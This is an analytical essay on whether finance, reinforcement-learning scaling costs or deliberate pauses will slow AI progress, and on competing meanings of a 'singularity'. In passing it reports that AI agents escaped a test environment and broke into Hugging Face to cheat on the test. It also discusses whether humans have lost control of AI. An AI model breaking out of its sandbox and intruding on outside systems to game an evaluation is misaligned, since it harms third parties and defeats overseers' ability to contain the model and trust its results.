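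Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, and lenders have since supplied nearly all of that sum. They lent $34.5 billion for chips alone, against Anthropic's promise to lease them for five years. The chip company Broadcom guarantees most of that debt, and Google guarantees part of the rent on the data centres. Lenders supplied $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, but charged 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%.

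This is good evidence that lenders will fund the next round of growth, but weaker evidence that they will fund later rounds, because the guarantees depend on a few suppliers that are also spending heavily. Google's free cash flow, for example, was negative in the third quarter.

Rising revenue is the best reason to expect the spending to continue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, put it above $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September. The two companies' combined annualized revenue is less than a fifth of what the four technology companies plan to spend in 2026, but AI is not the four companies' only reason for building data centres, and Google expects its servers to last about six years. If the two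 AI companies' revenue tripled again while capital spending rose by 70%, their revenue would equal about a third of that spending.

### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that the gains reasoning models can make with little extra compute are nearly over. He compares using more compute for reinforcement learning during training with using it to let the finished model think for longer about each request.

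His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. Letting the model think 100 times as long raised its score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Later charts for o3 and GPT-5 fit the same pattern, in which a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves scores about as much as a threefold increase in thinking time.

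Companies could still afford these huge increases because spending started from almost nothing. The table shows how costs grow under Ord's reasoning, with the cost of ordinary training on text set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

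Each row adds roughly the same improvement, but only the first two steps are cheap. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that one or two more steps were possible before the cheap gains ended.

That would leave longer thinking, which a company pays for at every use, whereas it pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users. In one of Ord's examples, most of the benefit of turning a Claude model into a reasoning model came from letting it write about 30 times as much. He also regards longer thinking as giving a model more time rather than more intelligence.

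In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" but only a little in 2026, so steady progress in 2026 is not evidence against his forecast. He suggests that scaling might become about half as important as before, though a new method could change this. He adds that time horizons could keep rising even as costs rise sharply, since METR's chart does not show what each attempt costs. This is a fair point, but it also means that the chart alone cannot test his forecast.

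### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the high costs last. It roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, which is still a rate of about fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen very fast.

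Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord describes the cost of the newest capability and Epoch AI describes the cost of an existing one. Suppose an AI first does a job for $50,000 when a person charges $5,000. If the AI's cost falls tenfold a year, it matches the person's price after one year, and if it falls fivefold, after about 17 months. On those numbers, expensive thinking delays the use of a new ability by a year or so but doesn't prevent it. Epoch AI warns that the fall in cost could slow, and that the small, cheap models behind much of it tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

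It also considers Ord's 10,000-fold figure uncertain, because it relies on slopes read from a few points on charts with little detail, and better training methods can change those slopes. In one smaller experiment, an improved method more than doubled the slope. If the same were true at the frontier, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold or less.

Rising costs per task can also mislead because longer tasks use more compute, even if a model is no more expensive for the same amount of work, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out. In a separate post, Redwood Research estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen. If so, companies could increase thinking about 30-fold, as much as in Ord's Claude example, before AI cost as much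 as people. The results for GPT-6 Astra without written-out reasoning also suggest that models have been getting better at each step as well as taking more steps.

### Why efficiency decides how much a limit matters

A limit on compute matters less if training methods improve quickly. Published estimates of that improvement range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, partly because they don't all measure the same thing. Matching last year's best model is much easier than building this year's, since a company can train a small model on a large one's answers. Estimates based on matching older models will therefore be higher than estimates of progress at the frontier.

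The next table assumes that the index now rises 14 points a year and that spending on training stops growing, so compute grows only because chips improve. The last column uses the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Share of today's progress due to compute | Index points per year with flat spending | Doubling time of the horizon |
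|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 59% | 7.7 | 7.8 months |
| 6-fold | 47% | 9.0 | 6.7 months |
| 16-fold | 37% | 10.1 | 5.9 months |
| 60-fold | 28% | 11.0 | 5.4 months |

Progress would slow to a little over half its present pace under the lowest estimate and by about a fifth under the highest. The smaller slowdown would be hard to see in a year of data. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, which fits the lower rows somewhat better.

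However, the table assumes that researchers would keep finding better methods at the same rate with less compute. Epoch AI's research suggests that final training runs use only a minority of companies' research compute, and that much of the rest goes to experiments. If efficiency's contribution also halved, the index would rise by 4.9 points a year in the first row and 6.0 in the last. Whether new methods depend on ever larger experiments therefore matters more than which published estimate is right.

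### Slowing down on purpose

Progress can also slow because companies choose to slow it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning in August, and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September after a series of incidents with its agents, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

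None of this would stand out on a chart. At 14 points a year, a two-week stop would reduce progress by about half a point, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. A longer pause would be visible, but at first it could look like a technical limit. The table compares a normal pace with three kinds of slowdown. The pause and the withheld releases both last for the second half of the first year.

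| | Points gained in year 1 | Points gained in year 2 | Shortfall after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Six-month pause in training | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Six months of withheld releases | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| Technical limit that halves the pace | 7 | 7 | 14 |

All three slowdowns have the same score after one year. In the second year, the public record catches up fully with the old trend if the company only withheld its models, stays parallel to it if training stopped, and falls further behind if there is a technical limit. A paused company might do better than the table shows, because chips keep arriving during the pause and researchers can plan the next run.

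Other evidence could distinguish the causes of a slowdown sooner. A pause usually has an announced date and affects one company, unless several agree to stop together. A technical limit would affect companies using similar methods at about the same time, and each would get less improvement from the same increase in compute. A shortage of chips or money would slow the growth of compute without changing how much improvement a given increase produces.

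Safety pauses are harder to distinguish from technical limits if they grow longer as models become more capable. Suppose every new model needs two more months of safety work than the last before a company will train its successor. Releases would come further apart, and the index would rise more and more slowly, as it might if the technology were reaching its limits. Outsiders would need the dates on which training stopped and resumed to tell the difference.

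## Whether a singularity has begun

In 2026, while AI companies were pausing some of their training, several AI leaders said a singularity had begun or was close. Few explained what they meant. The word has at least four older meanings, and evidence that matters for one can be irrelevant to the others.

### What the word has meant

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described the process that many people now have in mind. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought somebody would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended.

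In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used "singularity" to mean "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". John von Neumann had spoken of a singularity in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technological progress. For Vinge, a singularity required intelligence greater than ours, which would make the future unpredictable because people would no longer be shaping it. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, so the period he forecast has not yet ended.

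The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "singularity" with a book in 2005. He expects AI to match people by 2029 and people to merge with it by 2045, which he says will multiply our effective intelligence a billionfold. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, or one every six months or so over the 16 years between his two dates. That is slower than METR's time horizons are growing now. Intelligence and time horizons are different quantities, but by this arithmetic Kurzweil's singularity is finite and doesn't require growth to keep speeding up.

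The term "singularity" comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that it is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. Hyperbolic growth reaches such a point at a finite date.

### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "the takeoff has started" | Essay on his blog |
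| 20 May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "in the foothills of the singularity" | After Google's developer conference |
| 22 July 2026 | Elon Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | Post on X about recent AI advances |
| 25 July 2026 | Sam Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | *Relentless* podcast |
| 22 November 2026 | Elon Musk | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | Post on X after the Riemann proof |

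In AI circles, "takeoff" means the moment when AI begins to improve itself, according to Fortune (2025). Altman's claim in *The Gentle Singularity* was more modest. He wrote that researchers were using AI tools to help build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code without help. He expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", with each wonder soon becoming routine. He also expected that AI systems able to work out novel insights would arrive in 2026, and that year's results in mathematics support that prediction.

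His podcast remark had no such qualifications. It came days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Musk's July post replied to someone who had listed that attack among recent advances. Hassabis was more careful. He described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal for the singularity, according to Shivam in *AI singularity explained*.

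The Riemann proof set off another round of debate in November. Musk's post answered a joke by the commentator Liv Boeree that a question about the zeros of a function now affected the value of a trillion-dollar company. He didn't say which model he meant and gave no evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, replied that superintelligence had apparently arrived before a car that can drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

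Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that models will "clearly" be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He argues that AI surpassed the raw mental demands of everyday engineering and business in late 2024, when it mastered a school mathematics contest, and that the Riemann proof shows it now exceeds those of nearly every major field.

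Wang's own dates count against his conclusion. If AI has had enough raw intelligence for everyday engineering for two years, then something else explains why OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks of two to eight hours. He accepts that the models also needed knowledge of each field, context and practical know-how. AI research needs those too, so models could be intelligent enough to do it and still take years to automate it.

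### The sceptics

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, written in July, Gary Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined the term. He finds that no common definition fits, because people can still switch AI systems off, have not merged with computers, and can still see some way into the future. He once listed ten tasks as tests of AI that matches the best people, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and he counted at most two that AI could do. He also points to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired people.

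The rehiring is the weakest of these arguments, because a runaway process would start inside the AI companies, possibly long before it changed employment elsewhere. The ten tasks are good evidence that Good's machine, which has to be better than people at everything, has not been built, although Marcus counted them before the Riemann proof.

Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley said he doesn't believe the threshold has been met and doubted that Altman does either. He pointed to Altman's own recent remark that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is evidence against the claim that AI research already runs itself, but not against the gradual process Altman's essay describes, which could have started years before that date.

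The philosopher Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, though he thinks they still lack the ability to keep learning on the job. He doubts that anyone would notice a singularity beginning. He compares it to falling into a black hole, where a person passes the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, while "everything still seems the same as before", The Week quotes him as saying. The comparison is a good reason not to expect a dramatic moment, but it gives no reason to think that a singularity has begun, because someone far from any black hole would notice nothing either.

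Neither Russell nor Bostrom thinks that a singularity is impossible. The philosopher David Thorstad names both of them among the hypothesis's defenders.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, dismissed talk of the singularity and of AI consciousness as "made up", and according to TechCentral.ie he suggested that theorists often speculate about such things to seem intellectually superior. His comment about their motives doesn't address whether AI can speed up its own development. In March he had said that AGI had effectively arrived. That is compatible with dismissing the singularity, because AI could match people at most intellectual work without setting off a runaway process. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* reports that on another podcast he put "god AI" on a biblical or galactic timescale.

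### Why exponential growth is not a singularity

An exponential curve never reaches infinity at any finite date. It also has no special point at which something could begin. If y = a·e^(kt), then over any interval s

y(t + s)/y(t) = e^(ks)

The right-hand side doesn't contain t, so the curve looks the same from every point on it. With a doubling every four months, the coming year's gain is always eight times the past year's. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, says that an exponential always looks "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". He concludes that feeling as if we are at a critical point is no evidence that we are.

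Altman makes the same observation in his essay, writing that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". He means to reassure readers that people will cope. But if the curve looks the same from every point, it can't show that July 2026 was "the moment".

A mathematical singularity requires doubling times that keep shrinking. If the current doubling takes D months, and each later one takes a fixed fraction r of the time of the one before, the time left until the curve becomes infinite is

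D/(1 − r)

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until infinity if the current doubling takes four months |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months |
| 90% | 3.3 years |
| 99% | 33 years |
| 100% | Never |

The difference between the last two rows is far too small to see in a few years of data, so nobody can rule out a distant singularity of this kind. But there is no positive evidence of one so far. The doubling time of METR's horizons fell in 2024 and has since stayed between three and four months, and the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a fairly steady pace.

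Growth can also look hyperbolic for only a while. According to figures from Forbes that Shivam cites, Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's next leading model followed 186 days later, and the one after that 73 days later. Each gap was about 40% of the one before. If that had continued, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within about another seven weeks. Instead, the gap has averaged about 60 days in 2026.

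In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen fitted hyperbolas, which reach infinity at a finite date, to several measures related to AI and arrived at a Tuesday in 2034. Pedersen doesn't take the infinity literally and treats the date as the point where the trend can't go on, either because something new replaces it or because it levels off and the hyperbola was wrong. The measure that was growing hyperbolically was human attention to AI, and that growth would explain a surge of talk about the singularity whether or not one had started.

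A self-sustaining loop would shorten the doubling times only if AI's help with research grew faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. METR found a single doubling of the pace at Anthropic, which doesn't establish that AI's help is growing that fast.

### Superhuman ability, prediction and control

Good's ultraintelligent machine does not exist. Today's models far outdo most people at mathematics, but they retain nothing between sessions without notes, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. Some evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly. In August, Live Science reported that the best AI score on the ARC-AGI test was 30.2%, while humans scored close to 100%. Within weeks, GPT-6 Astra had more than doubled the best AI score.

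Vinge's version gives the executives a better case than Good's, because it doesn't require a machine to work alone. One of his four routes to greater-than-human intelligence is a link between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent. He thought this might be much easier than pure AI. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved what mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859, so together they arguably qualify, at least in number theory.

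Marcus and LeCun objected that Claude needed a researcher's guidance and open-source software that mathematicians had built, according to Capital's *Inteligența artificială a făcut o descoperire uluitoare*. This is a fair reply to Musk's claim that superintelligence had arrived, but it doesn't count against Vinge's human–machine teams, which include human guidance.

Vinge also required that the old ways of predicting the future stop working, and so far they still work for some things. Astra's time horizon fell between the values predicted by two of the trends that METR had published eight months earlier, in January. Single events have been harder to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, notes that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035. But people have rarely been able to predict when a particular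 theorem would be proved, even without AI.

AI capability can be predicted only a short way ahead, reasonably well for a year and very poorly after two. The competing growth curves that start from Astra's 40 hours give horizons that differ by a factor of about five for September 2027 and almost 300 for September 2028. Vinge wrote of science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", but how far ahead people can see is a matter of degree. The uncertainty about AI comes from not knowing which curve is right, an ordinary forecasting problem, rather than from superhuman minds having taken over.

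Some definitions also require that people have lost control of AI. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman because he thought the Hugging Face attack showed that AI had already "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a true singularity AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. He said these agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

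Companies also stopped training runs in August and September, which they could not have done if the process were already beyond human control. But one company's ability to stop training its own models doesn't mean that anyone can stop the industry. More than 1,100 researchers at AI companies signed a statement in July asking governments to prepare ways of slowing development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Vinge argued in 1993 that a law against such machines would merely ensure that someone else built them first. Under this definition, whether people have lost control depends as much on politics as on AI, and the answer could change in either direction even if the models stayed the same.

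Kurzweil's merger has not begun in any literal sense. His own date for it is still 19 years away.

### How the weakest skill could limit the loop

Uneven progress would be a general argument against a runaway loop. If AI research needs ten skills and AI has mastered nine, the tenth limits how fast the research can go.

Suppose that a team needs 100 days to develop a better model. AI can do 90 days' worth of the work, and people have to do the other 10, which they spend deciding what to build and which results to trust. If AI makes its 90 days instant, the project takes 10 days, so it goes ten times as fast. A more capable AI can't shorten it further unless it takes over some of the people's 10 days. In general, if a share p of the work becomes instant,

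speed-up = 1/(1 − p)

Altman writes that the rate of progress would obviously be very different if AI let researchers do a decade of research in a year or a month. The formula gives the share of the work that would have to become instant for that to happen.

| Speed-up of research | Share that must become instant |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (AI's effect at Anthropic, implied by METR's estimates) | 38% |
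| 10-fold (a decade in a year) | 90% |
| 120-fold (a decade in a month) | 99.2% |

Each further doubling of speed requires halving the share of the work that people still do, from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5%. A skill that AI never acquires therefore limits how large the speed-up can get, even if it is only a small part of the job.

This argues against unlimited acceleration but still allows a great deal of acceleration first. If all of AI progress sped up tenfold, a time horizon that now doubles every four months would double every 12 days. Growth would still be exponential, at a faster rate, and there would be no singularity in the mathematical sense, though few people living through it would care about the distinction.

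Experiments, like human judgement, are slow. Inc. Russia notes that AI can't shorten the real experiments that physics, chemistry and biology depend on, and that scientists have more and more AI-generated results to check. The nearest equivalent in AI research is a large training run, which takes weeks however well designed it is. LeCun's point about driving may also matter, because Altman's essay imagines robots that build chip factories and data centres. A model doesn't need to drive to write a better training algorithm, but a loop that includes hardware would need the physical skills at which AI is still weak.

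OpenAI's success rates vary widely across its own research tasks, which supports the weakest-skill argument. So does the verdict of METR's staff on AI-designed evaluations, since designing a good evaluation is part of AI research. However, weak skills have kept improving, including some that seemed far behind, such as using a computer through its screen. The argument holds only if at least one necessary skill stays weak, and nobody has shown that any will.

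### Whether AI research needs broad ability

The opposing view is that AI research is mostly checkable, so AI could automate it without being good at everything. Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. The uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce some that is.

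This reply also exposes a gap in Good's argument. Good defined his machine as better than people at everything, but his explosion depends only on its ability to design machines. A program that was superhuman at AI research but couldn't write screenplays, drive or do philosophy could still start the process. If so, most of the tasks on Marcus's list are irrelevant to whether an explosion can begin.

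An Anthropic experiment described by Shivam supports the reply. Claude agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety research where performance could be scored. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the available gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic concluded that models still have large gaps in judgement when they choose their own goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". The experiment shows that AI can do very well at research once somebody has made it checkable, but not who will make it checkable in future.

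The word "better" is also ambiguous. Companies mostly judge whether a new model is better than the last one by its performance on checkable tasks. A loop that relied on such tests could produce AI that was superhuman at everything testable while its judgement barely improved. Such a loop might be dangerous, and might even accelerate out of control, but it would not produce the machine that Good described.

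Results in other fields don't automatically help build better AI either. Bauschard (2026) argues in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that AI is now producing new knowledge and that people are using some of it to build better AI. One of his examples is OpenAI's proof that the exponent measuring the difficulty of matrix multiplication, the basic operation in AI models, is at most 2.25. But a lower exponent doesn't by itself make training faster. The methods behind earlier records have so much overhead that they are slower than ordinary ones for matrices of any practical size. People have also long used tools to make better tools, as the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft told Live Science. Programmers have used compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, to build better compilers for decades without any runaway growth.

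The best evidence for the reply comes from Anthropic, where METR attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI even though models were still poor at tasks that call for judgement. So AI can speed up AI research considerably without broad ability. It may still need broad ability to sustain the acceleration without more people and chips, and METR's estimate of AI's present effect is well below what sustaining it that way would take.

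AI may also be able to replace some judgement with trial and error. Suppose that one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas works, but only one in 20 of an AI's. The AI then needs 20 experiments for each success instead of five. If it can write and run them by itself, it uses four times as much computing power but no extra human time. This works for small experiments, which companies can run by the thousand, but not for the largest training runs, because no company can afford 20 of those to find one that succeeds.
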